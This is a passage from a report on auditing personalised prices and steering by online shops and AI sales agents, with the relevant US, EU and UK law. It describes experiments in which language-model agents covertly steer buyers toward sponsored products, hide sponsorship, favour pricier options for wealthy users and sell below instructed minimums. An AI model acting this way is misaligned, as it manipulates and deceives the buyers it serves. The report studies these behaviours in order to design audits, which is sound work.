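Hannak and colleagues counted all of this as personalisation because they included any difference caused by information held in or sent by the visitor's browser. A narrower definition would exclude much of it. The lower prices on Cheaptickets and Orbitz were labelled "Members Only", so they look like open discounts. Expedia assigned visitors to groups at random. Home Depot may have used separate software for its mobile site. The clearest case of personalised pricing is Travelocity's unlabelled discount for Apple users, whom Orbitz had steered towards expensive hotels.

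Orbitz confirmed the members' deals, and Expedia confirmed the A/B tests. But Expedia denied personalising rental car prices, although recruited users had seen more differences in those prices than had appeared in the clean browsers. Northeastern University, where the team worked, reports that the researchers rechecked their data and got the same result. They couldn't reproduce it with any of the fake accounts, so nobody outside Expedia knows what caused the difference.

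### Location matters more than the device

Hannak and colleagues made every search appear to come from Boston because another team had already found that location affected prices. In a 2012 audit, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues found that the prices of e-books and office equipment varied with the shopper's location, and that some prices also depended on which website the shopper had come from. They summarise that audit in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013).

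The 2013 study used a browser tool called $heriff. A shopper who wondered about a price highlighted it and clicked a button. The tool then requested the same page from 14 places around the world and showed the shopper the price at each. Between January and May 2013, 340 people in 18 countries used it to check products on 600 sites. The researchers then chose 21 retailers where prices had varied and checked up to 100 products at each, every day for a week.

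At most of these retailers, the highest price for a product was 10% to 30% above the lowest. A few cheap products cost three times as much in one place as in another. Finland was generally the most expensive location, while the United States and Brazil tended to be cheaper. Prices also differed within countries, and one home improvement retailer consistently charged more in New York than in Chicago. The researchers discarded any difference that exchange rates could explain, and found that taxes and shipping didn't account for the rest. Local competition or costs might still explain it. One photography shop's prices were higher in one place than in another by the same percentage across its whole range, which looks more like a regional price list than prices set for each buyer.

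Mikians and colleagues also trained two artificial shoppers, one affluent and one careful with money, to test whether browsing history affected prices. With time and location held fixed, both saw the same prices.

Other searches for personalised prices have also found little. Vissers and colleagues looked at 25 airlines' websites in 2014 and, as Hannak and colleagues report, found no evidence of price discrimination. However, a small personal adjustment to an airline fare would be hard to detect because fares change for so many other reasons. For its 2018 market study, the European Commission sent mystery shoppers to online shops in several countries. It found no consistent, systematic personalisation of prices, although shops often ranked offers differently for different shoppers.

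*An Empirical Study on Price Differentiation Based on System Fingerprints* (Hupperich, Tatang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a buyer's device affects hotel and rental car prices. A website can read a device's screen size, language, browser plug-ins and other settings, which together form a fingerprint that often identifies the device. The researchers collected 332 fingerprints from real devices and built a program that could imitate any of them while searching for rooms. It filled in the search forms as a person would, for dates far in the future and away from public holidays. Prices varied with location, but they varied with the fingerprint only in isolated cases, with no systematic pattern.

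These results are weaker evidence about AI sales agents than they may seem. Each audit tested particular cues on particular sites, and Hannak and colleagues say that their method can't show that personalisation is absent. Most of the cues were also poor guides to willingness to pay. A hotel can learn very little about what a guest would pay from the size of their screen. It can learn more from a conversation with its sales agent, as when Mira told the agent that somebody else was paying.

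### Instacart's random prices

The largest recent test of a shop involved Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports the test, which the think tank ran with the testing organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers on video calls added the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop to their Instacart baskets at the same time, then sent in screenshots and answered questions about themselves. The tests covered three Safeway supermarkets and two Target stores. Of the 437 participants, 193 provided complete and correct data. The others had often missed an item or chosen the wrong size or shop, a common problem when volunteers collect the data.

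Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. When an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%. The organisers calculated that this could cost a family of four $1,200 a year, but that figure is the gap between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. If prices are assigned to shoppers at random and reassigned from time to time, most of the difference would even out.

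The shoppers fell into distinct groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Minnesota, nearly all of them were in one of seven groups. Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. Consistent with this, the organisers found no meaningful price differences by age, race, sex or income, or, where they had the information, by how often people used Instacart. But they had fewer than 40 usable shoppers per shop on average, so they could have missed a modest effect, and they couldn't test for anything they hadn't asked about.

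If Instacart's description is right, this was a random price test and not personalised pricing, because a richer or more hurried shopper was just as likely as anyone else to see the eggs at $3.99. An auditor could check this by giving the same person two identical new accounts. That person would often see different prices on the two accounts if prices were assigned at random, but should usually see the same prices if they were personalised.

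Random price tests can still lead to personalised prices. Dubé and Misra used data from ZipRecruiter's random prices to calculate a price for each business. Instacart also told the organisers that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Instacart later ended all tests of item prices and promised that two families buying the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices. But Consumer Reports says Instacart will still let shops and brands test promotions and discounts on customers. An auditor who repeated the audit and recorded only shelf prices would miss these offers.

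The test also found that shoppers offered the same price were sometimes shown different "original" prices. At one Safeway, every shopper saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out original price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. Shoppers who saw the higher original price appeared to be getting a better deal.

### When the price keeps moving

In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports ran a similar test on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, in which 174 volunteers checked fares for the same journeys at nearly the same time (*Different Prices for the Same Ride*, 2026). On the 30 routes checked remotely, the median difference between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. A Consumer Reports petition page, *The price for your ride should be fair!* (2026), gives this difference as about 50%. For one Lyft journey across Kansas City, 55 people saw 29 different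 prices.

Ride fares are harder to compare than egg prices because the supply of drivers changes from minute to minute. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) argues that the volunteers were pricing different trips, because fares can change within seconds and a screenshot shows the time only to the minute. The app also holds a fare for a while after showing it, so two people could have taken screenshots in the same minute of fares they had requested at different times. Uber adds that a burst of requests for one route could itself have looked like a rise in demand. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers behind the 2014 audit of 16 websites, told Consumer Reports that he doubted a few dozen people could have had so large an effect.

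Uber also says that more than 80% of the pre-discount fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median. This is consistent with the 42.4% figure, which compares the extremes. When 18 people in Phoenix recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m., their fares ranged from about $55 to $60 before discounts and from $41.21 to $56.96 after them. Both companies deny personalising the basic fare but acknowledge using personal data for promotions. Consumer Reports doesn't dispute the denial but questions whether market conditions alone can explain the differences.

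The test can't settle that question, mainly because it had no matched pairs of accounts. If each volunteer had requested fares at the same time on two phones with matching new accounts, the difference between the phones would have shown how much fares vary because of timing, GPS errors and the other factors Uber mentions. Hannak and colleagues had done much the same for hotel prices twelve years earlier.

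### What carries over to a conversation

An auditor could test the hotel's agent with almost the same twin method. Two identical Miras and one Tom would write to the agent in the same minute, and the auditor would measure the noise by comparing the replies to the two Miras. Because a language model's replies vary by chance, the auditor would need many more repetitions than for a web page.

Copying a request is harder when the seller is an agent that holds a conversation. $heriff could fetch the same page from 14 places because a page has an address, and the researchers' computer in 2014 could duplicate a search because a search is a single message. But if the agent asks one Mira when she will arrive and the other whether she wants breakfast, the same reply would look very odd from one of them. The car testers dealt with this by memorising answers to likely questions and using a formula for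 their bids, and software can follow such rules more consistently than people. It would also help to record the first quote separately, as Ayres and Siegelman did, because the test buyer has had little chance to influence it.

The objection about demeanour is much weaker in a text chat. Two test buyers can send otherwise identical messages, and an auditor can randomly decide which of them has the expensive phone or mentions the conference. Nobody could randomly assign a car tester's race. But an agent may also draw conclusions from spelling, politeness or slang, and an auditor who gives every test buyer the same neat prose would not detect this.

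Fake accounts can also miss results that real customers get, and conversation probably makes this problem worse. On Newegg and Sears, real users got results that none of the fake accounts in 2014 could reproduce, possibly because real people had longer and messier histories. A retailer's agent may know what a customer has bought over ten years and what she asked it last month, but it has no such history for a test buyer created last week.

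## What experiments show AI agents do with prices and recommendations

An auditor who gets two different answers from a shop's agent can usually only guess why, because the shop keeps the agent's instructions and customer records private. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own agent, writing its instructions, inventing its customers and changing one thing at a time. Most experiments so far work this way, so they show how a model behaves under known instructions, but Walmart or a hotel chain may instruct its own agent quite differently.

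For each result, it matters whether the researchers told the agent to sell, because a hotel may not know about steering it never asked for.

### Agents told to promote certain products

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built an online bookshop to measure how much an agent can change what people choose. The 2,012 participants were US residents who regularly read e-books. From a catalogue of 5,495 real titles costing between $2.99 and $10, each picked one book to receive. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an agent running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each search by the agent returned five books, one of them sponsored.

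Somebody choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| What participants used | Was the agent told to persuade? | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | No agent | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Agent that showed sponsored books first | No | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive agent | Yes | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive agent, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | Yes | 55.5% | 35.1% |
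| Subtle agent | Yes, and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books that participants named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, which is the main reason the scores are low. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuasive agent without labels reported any bias, but when they did, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored.

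Replacing the search page with an agent made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point increase could easily be chance. Nearly all of the effect came from instructing the agent to persuade. The warning and labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant either.

The agents steered people mostly through their descriptions of the books. The persuasive agent wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about the others, linked it to the participant's tastes more often, and added caveats to the alternatives. Outright false claims were rare. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the agent had added more caveats about the rest, but the researchers didn't control which tactics the agent used, so the caveats may not have caused the choice. An auditor who recorded only which books appeared and in what order would have seen much the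 same list whether 26.8% or 61.2% of people were choosing sponsored books.

Whether the persuasion harmed anyone is less clear. At the end, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer people in the persuasion groups kept theirs. But this was a laboratory setup in which nobody spent their own money. People might resist persuasion more, or regret the purchase more, when buying something expensive such as a sofa.

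The experiment also didn't involve personalised steering. The agent personalised its arguments, but it had no reason to push sponsored books harder on one person than on another. If a hotel's agent pushed deluxe rooms equally hard on Mira and Tom, an audit that only compared the two of them would miss the steering, however strong it was.

### Recommendations that depend on the buyer's wealth

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second laboratory study, used a weaker instruction and tested whether rich and poor users got the same advice. It had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking website, with standing instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain sponsoring airlines. An invented user asked for help choosing a flight, and the researchers gave the model two options, a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at little more than half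 the price. Details such as the user's occupation suggested that the user was rich or poor. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and reasoning setting.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to well-off users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. This gap varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 recommended the expensive flight 62 percentage points more often to well-off users, while the gap for Claude 4.5 Opus was only 2 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper gives the gap as 47 points in one place and 57 in another.

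The gap also depended on whether the models reasoned in writing before answering. When they did, they recommended the expensive flight to well-off users 17.5 points more often. They also recommended it to poorer users slightly less often, though that decrease could be due to chance. An operator could therefore widen the gap between Mira and Tom just by switching on a feature meant to improve answers.

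In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and on average they didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, but some models changed how they described the flights. When GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on mentioned the sponsored flight, it described that flight more favourably than the requested one in 43% of cases for a well-off user, compared with 18% for a poorer user. A check for false claims wouldn't detect this kind of personalised persuasion.

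*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to well-off users. Only three of these gaps, of 21 to 24 percentage points, were statistically significant individually, but it is unlikely that all ten would be in the same direction by chance.

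These results match what economics predicts for a seller that responds to willingness to pay, but the models may have been sparing people an expense they couldn't afford rather than trying to earn more for the website. To separate these explanations, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had and how much commission the website would earn. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was less consistent. When Maier and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate from 10–15% to about 90%.

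Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, presumably because someone with $500 can't buy a flight that costs over $1,200. A model maximising the website's income would have responded more to the commission. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems instead to have followed a rough rule of recommending the sponsored flight to anyone who can pay for it. That might be kinder than deliberate exploitation, but a well-off traveller still pays twice as much for a flight on a similar schedule, and an auditor who sees only the recommendations can't tell the two apart.

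Maier and colleagues also looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective was to ask the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the OpenAI models. The request for the cheapest acceptable flight may account for most of this drop, since it cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5% without any mention of a table. Nobody tested the table without that request.

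Asking for the cheapest room is a good way to rule out differences in what two guests want, but it may also stop the steering that the auditor is looking for. A test buyer should therefore ask an open question first, as most real customers would, and ask for the cheapest option later.

The exact percentages in both studies deserve some caution. Maier and colleagues used other language models to read each reply and decide which flight it recommended. For the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model read them. An early version of their software gave 4.7%, because the reading model ran out of space before answering and the software recorded the result as unclear. The sponsored rate fell after users asked for the cheapest flight, whichever model read the replies.

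### Steering without any instruction to sell

The best evidence that an agent can treat buyers differently without being told to comes from personal agents, which work for the buyer. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models, none of which was instructed to sell anything or to favour expensive products. The agents were built for laboratory tests, with invented users and fixed prices.

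Each agent had to recommend five options from a list of 200. The options were flights between Denver and Chicago, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. The researchers created 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Half were wealthy and half were in financial trouble. The requests gave no hint of this. A user might just write that he had a meeting in Chicago, and the agent could then read his profile or emails.

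Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every type of purchase with reliable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap. The flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average, and the insurance plans cost $284 more a month. GPT-5.5 had gaps of $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. The table shows how the flight gap changed for two models.

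| Situation | Gap for Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could look up the user's whole profile | $198 | $177 |
| Agent could open two of the user's emails | $248 | $175 |
| Agent could open the whole inbox | $59 | $91 |
| User asked for the cheapest flight | $20 | $208 |

Some of this may be good service, since wealthy users tended to get direct flights and better seats, which many wealthy people would choose. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone was better or worse off. However, compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, the agents recommended flights that cost $85 more when the user was wealthy and $51 less when the user was poorer. For insurance, the recommendations cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer ones. Most of the gap therefore came from recommending more expensive options to the wealthy.

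The good-service explanation is much weaker when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, although the list included a flight for $91. Each figure is an average over five recommendations, so a wealthy user may still have seen a cheap flight among them. But both groups made the same request, and the agents rarely told users that they had weighed anything besides price. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, asking for the cheapest flight nearly eliminated the price difference between the groups. Stating a maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated it for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

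Priyanshu and colleagues then blocked the agents' access to one attribute at a time. When the agents couldn't see the user's finances, flight gaps that had ranged from $92 to $198 shrank to between −$1 and $17. Blocking job, health, life events or neighbourhood generally left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see the user's job, its insurance gap rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The researchers suspect that the agents relied more heavily on the financial information that remained. That may be right, but the 40% rise is the largest change among many comparisons, and chance tends to exaggerate the largest result.

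The paper concludes that hiding individual attributes isn't enough, because an agent can work out a user's wealth from other information. The blocking results only partly support this. When the user's finances were hidden, the flight gap almost disappeared, even though the agents could still see the user's job and neighbourhood, which are good clues to wealth. The email results are better evidence, because the agent had no profile listing the user's finances. But two of the emails were about money, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it chose those two in 97% of trials. When agents could see only the subject lines, none showed a significant gap.

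The invented users were also easier to tell apart than real people, because each was either rich or in trouble. Every trial was a single request, so the results don't show what happens over a long conversation. The three Gemini models invented insurance plans, doctoral programmes or their prices so often that the researchers left out five of the 39 combinations of model and purchase.

A sales agent could run on one of these models. If an auditor finds that a hotel's agent recommends more expensive rooms to guests who seem wealthy, the hotel may not have asked for it, since eight models did something similar without commercial instructions. That wouldn't excuse the hotel, because it chose the model and decided what guest data to give it.

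A personal agent that behaves this way could also reveal its user's wealth to a seller. According to *When Agents Shop for You*, this can happen even if the seller has no cookies, demographic data or browsing history. If Mira's agent asked only about deluxe rooms, the hotel's agent would learn something about her without knowing her name.

### When the agent sets the price

The experiments described so far kept each product's price fixed. Fewer experiments have let a model choose the price, and they have mostly tested how well models bargain rather than whether they treat buyers differently.

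In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain with one another 15,000 times over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. The seller had a secret minimum price and the buyer a secret maximum. The researchers told both sides to get the best deal they could and suggested tactics, such as starting with an extreme offer. The bargaining took place in a simulator, and the models date from 2025.

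OpenAI's o3 was the most successful seller. It opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then lowered its price quickly enough to reach a deal 95.6% of the time when one was possible. On average, it captured 77% of the gap between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. It captured 88.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave in quickly, but only 67.7% against another copy of itself. With a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $200, those two shares would mean prices of about $188 and $168.

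Bergemann and colleagues call this first-degree price discrimination, because the seller uses a series of offers to discover what each buyer will pay. Buyers do pay different amounts for the same thing, but the sellers had no personal data about them, so the price depended on the haggling and not on who the buyer was. The same may have been true of the mattress chatbot Nibble. Two test buyers following identical scripts would not reveal price differences that result from haggling.

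In some of the experiment's negotiations, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations. A hotel that writes "never go below £130" in its agent's prompt, without enforcing the limit in code, could therefore sell a room to a persistent guest for £125. An auditor might mistake that error for a personalised discount.

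Models with less guidance do worse. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) tested three models as sellers of optional extras for a Mercedes, such as leather seats and a better sound system. The models had no special training but were prompted to pursue profit. They could see each simulated buyer's age group, income group, household type and intended use of the car, but not how much the buyer would pay. They had up to five rounds to reach a price.

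They almost always settled in the first. All three reached a deal more than 99% of the time, but the best, DeepSeek V4 Flash, earned an average profit of $6,749 per buyer, only slightly more than the $6,572 earned by a seller making random offers. A simple rule that started high and lowered its price in steps earned $14,774, even though it lost more than a quarter of its sales. A longer, more detailed prompt reduced DeepSeek's profit to $4,143.

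These figures may make the models look worse at pricing than they are. If each option in Lei's catalogue is equally likely to appear, an average bundle has a list price of about $13,700, and Lei sets the seller's cost at half the list price. DeepSeek made a profit of $6,816 per completed sale, so it charged roughly the list price. The simple rule made a profit of about $20,300 per sale, so it charged roughly twice the list price. The simulated buyers often accepted that, but a real buyer could look up the options on Mercedes's website. Lei doesn't conclude from this simulation that language models are generally bad at pricing.

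It would also be risky to rely on poor bargaining to protect buyers. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the share of the gains the models captured but also made them lose some deals. A seller can also have conventional software set the price, like the pricing tool that returned £160 for Mira, and use the language model only for the conversation.

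Neither study shows whether a model would charge Mira more than Tom because of who they are. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), which tests models that choose a product version and a price for each customer, deliberately leaves out all information about the customer's identity. Lei's sellers did see income groups, so their offers might show whether this happens, but the paper reports only average profits and leaves fairness between groups for later work. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving a seller model two buyers who want the same room, send the same messages and differ only in their profiles, and letting the model choose the price.

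### Sales agents on real websites

Javo is a commercial sales agent that its maker trained on 4.6 million conversations between buyers and sellers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo on 100 live websites, including clothes shops, furniture shops and hotels. From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo or an agent running on GPT-5.2. Some visitors to 20 of the sites got a human salesperson. Both AI agents had instructions to sell, and the GPT-5.2 agent also had advice from a professional sales trainer.

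Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Javo turned 21.6% more of the people who started a conversation into customers or sales leads than the GPT-5.2 agent did. Javo did about as well as the human salespeople, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. If these results are right, companies have a strong reason to train agents specifically to sell, and most experiments may understate what such agents can do because they use general-purpose models.

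There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no public registration or independent statistical review. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent but 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which would mean that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6% compared with having no agent. That is possible, as Tannenbaum cites an earlier field study in which an AI chatbot that served shoppers before they bought raised a retailer's sales by 16.3%, but a model without special tuning underperformed.

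The trial didn't test personalised pricing. A filter checked every price and discount against the website's own data before the visitor saw it, so the agents had little opportunity to invent a personal price. If a website's own pricing software had charged two visitors different amounts, the filter would presumably have let both prices through. The trial's reported results also don't show whether Javo recommended more expensive products to visitors who seemed wealthier. In 78% of conversations, Javo linked its recommendations to a need the visitor had stated, compared with 58% for the GPT-5.2 agent. This could reflect better service, more effective steering or both.

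No public study or official finding seems to have shown that a deployed AI sales agent quotes buyers different prices because of their personal data. This is weak evidence that none does, since few people have tested real agents for it and sellers rarely publish their pricing rules. Better evidence may come from the companies. *FTC probes whether major US companies charge customers different prices* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, ordered nine large companies, including Delta, Uber and Walmart, to reveal whether they use personal data to set prices. The order doesn't mean that any of them has done anything wrong.

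## Deciding what the audit must prove under current law

Charging two people different prices for the same room is legal in most places. If a hotel's agent quotes Mira £160 and Tom £150, whether the hotel has broken a law depends on where Mira is, what the hotel is selling and what it told her. So an auditor should choose a law and work out what would prove a breach of it before creating any test buyers.

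Most of the relevant laws require proof of one or more of five claims: that the price depends on the buyer's personal data, that the seller didn't disclose this, that the case involves a product or type of data the law singles out, that a protected group pays more, or that the seller misled or manipulated the buyer. An outside auditor sees only what a customer can see, so can test some of these claims much better than others.

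### Disclosure rules in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It explained how it would do so in *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published on 19 August. Where buyers reasonably expect that a price won't depend on their personal data, the FTC thinks a seller should clearly disclose that it has personalised the price, the basis for doing so, and the types of data it used. A seller that doesn't would probably be breaking the law. Telling a buyer only that a price was "specially selected" would probably be misleading too.

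The statement is only a proposal. The FTC took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026), and doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version wouldn't bind anyone, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that the seller had broken an existing law.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect what the consumer did. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test requires intent, so if the hotel's model gave Tom a discount and refused Mira one, the hotel could be liable even if nobody had instructed the model to do so.

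The FTC gives seven examples of likely breaches. In one, a hotel charges a guest more because data suggest the guest is travelling for a funeral or other "can't-miss personal business," which is close to Mira's conference. In another, a ride-hailing company charges people more if they have no rival's app on their phones. This resembles giving a discount only to guests who, like Tom, seem to be comparing hotels.

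What buyers expect from a sales agent is less clear. The FTC relies mainly on the listed price, which shoppers assume is the same for everyone, and it accepts that personalised pricing is normal in some markets. A hotel could argue that a chat is one of those markets. The argument seems fairly strong if the agent openly invites offers, as the mattress chatbot Nibble did, and weak if the agent tells Mira that £160 is "the rate for Friday." An auditor should therefore keep the exact words around each price quote.

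New York State's disclosure law, in force since 10 November 2025, is easier to test. According to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of state laws by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a seller must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when an algorithm uses a consumer's personal data to set a price. The statute, published on Public.Law as *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, exempts insurers and many financial institutions, but not hotels. Another law firm, BCLP, notes that the state can seek $1,000 per violation without proving that any individual was harmed.

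The auditor needs to show that the price depended on personal data and that the label was missing. Buyers' expectations don't matter. A seller might dispute whether a remark typed into a chat is personal data, particularly if the agent would respond the same way to anyone who made it. The auditor can avoid this argument by first testing cues from the buyer's account or device, such as past bookings, and testing remarks separately.

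### American bans

Since 1 October 2026, Maryland law has barred food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services from using personal data to charge a particular consumer more for food exempt from sales tax. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), a comparison of the new state laws by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists many exceptions, including promotions, loyalty programmes, cost differences and prices that consumers get by agreeing to provide data.

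These exceptions make it hard to prove that someone paid more. Suppose a supermarket raises a price by 10% and sends a promotional coupon to nearly all its customers. Those without a coupon pay more than everyone else, but the supermarket can say it charged them the normal price. DLA Piper asks in the subtitle of *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) whether the law could be "a recipe for higher shelf prices." Consumer Reports thinks the law has too many loopholes and weak enforcement. The state must give a seller 45 days to fix a violation before taking action.

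A separate clause of Maryland's law bars the same businesses from using data that reveal a legally protected characteristic, such as race, to offer, advertise or sell something in a way that denies the person an advantage other people get. This clause covers more than food and more than prices. A supermarket's agent could break it by hiding good deals from customers it classified as belonging to a particular ethnic group, even if every price stayed the same. Outside auditors could show that the offers differed, but would struggle to show that the agent had used the protected data.

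From 1 July 2027, Connecticut will ban personalised pricing by retailers and food delivery services, with exceptions for discounts and differences in cost. Its definition of a retailer covers sellers of physical and digital goods, so the ban does not apply to hotels. A hotel that personalises prices online must instead display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA," unless the price is a discount or a genuine market price. An auditor would therefore need to know what the hotel normally charges.

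New Jersey's ban starts on 1 August 2027 and covers groceries, including household cleaning items and pet food. It applies whether personal data raise or lower the price, so an auditor doesn't need to establish a normal price. Sellers may still offer discounts whose conditions are public and the same for everyone. Customers can sue for triple damages, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it is not yet clear how courts would calculate a customer's loss.

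Cities have begun to go further by banning personalised pricing, usually called "surveillance pricing" in the American debate. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council passed a ban covering online and in-shop prices, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction, according to Kim (2026), *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the council voted 44–5 and that Seattle's ban had become law the month before. New York City's bill would still allow genuine discounts, including those for veterans, students and loyalty-scheme members. New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June, which would replace the disclosure law, but the governor had not signed it by 2 September.

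California came close to a ban covering most retailers. LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026) records that the state senate passed the bill by 22 votes to 14 on 31 August. The assembly still had to approve the senate's changes, and Gizmodo reports that the bill missed the deadline to reach the governor. California has a pricing-algorithm law in force, but it concerns tools that use competitors' data, which could help sellers collude. Colorado's governor vetoed a ban, according to Grocery Dive.

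Apart from Maryland's clause on protected characteristics, these state and city laws cover prices, not steering. If the hotel's agent shows Mira only deluxe rooms, at the same prices everyone else pays, the hotel doesn't need a label and hasn't broken a ban. The FTC's proposal is also about prices, although Section 5 covers any deceptive sales practice. The case under Section 5 would be much stronger if the agent told Mira that a deluxe room was the cheapest available when a standard room was free.

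### The European Union and Britain

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required an online seller to tell consumers before they buy if it has used automated decision-making to personalise the price. The seller needn't say which data it used or whether personalisation raised or lowered the price. The rule doesn't cover dynamic pricing that responds only to demand. It applies to hotel rooms but not to airline tickets, because the directive leaves most passenger transport to other laws.

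Britain left the EU before this rule took effect and didn't copy it. An auditor of a British hotel would have to rely on more general law, mainly the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Like the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the act prohibits misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling. The auditor must usually show that the practice was likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

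These laws cover steering and persuasion as well as prices. If the agent tells Mira that a room is the "last one at this rate," an auditor can have several other buyers ask for the same room straight afterwards. If the agent offers them all that rate, the claim was probably false. The EU and Britain also ban some practices outright, such as falsely saying that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the buyer. In those cases, the auditor doesn't have to show any effect on the buyer's decision.

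Steering is harder to prove when everything the agent says is true, because a transcript alone doesn't show whether the agent changed the buyer's choice. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, only the comparison with an ordinary search page showed the agent's effect on buyers' choices.

EU law also requires sites that compare different sellers' offers to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, and bans them from hiding paid placement in search results. These rules would cover a booking site's assistant, but not an agent that recommends only its own hotel's rooms.

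Data protection law determines whether the seller was entitled to use the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data and must tell people why it is using the data. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A £10 difference on a hotel room is unlikely to have such an effect, though European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a price high enough to shut someone out of a service could. Britain has its own version of the GDPR and loosened the restriction on automated decisions in 2025.

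An outside auditor can rarely see what data a company used. But if a hotel's privacy notice says it uses past bookings only to remember guests' preferences, and two accounts that differ only in their past bookings get different quotes, the auditor has good reason to suspect a breach.

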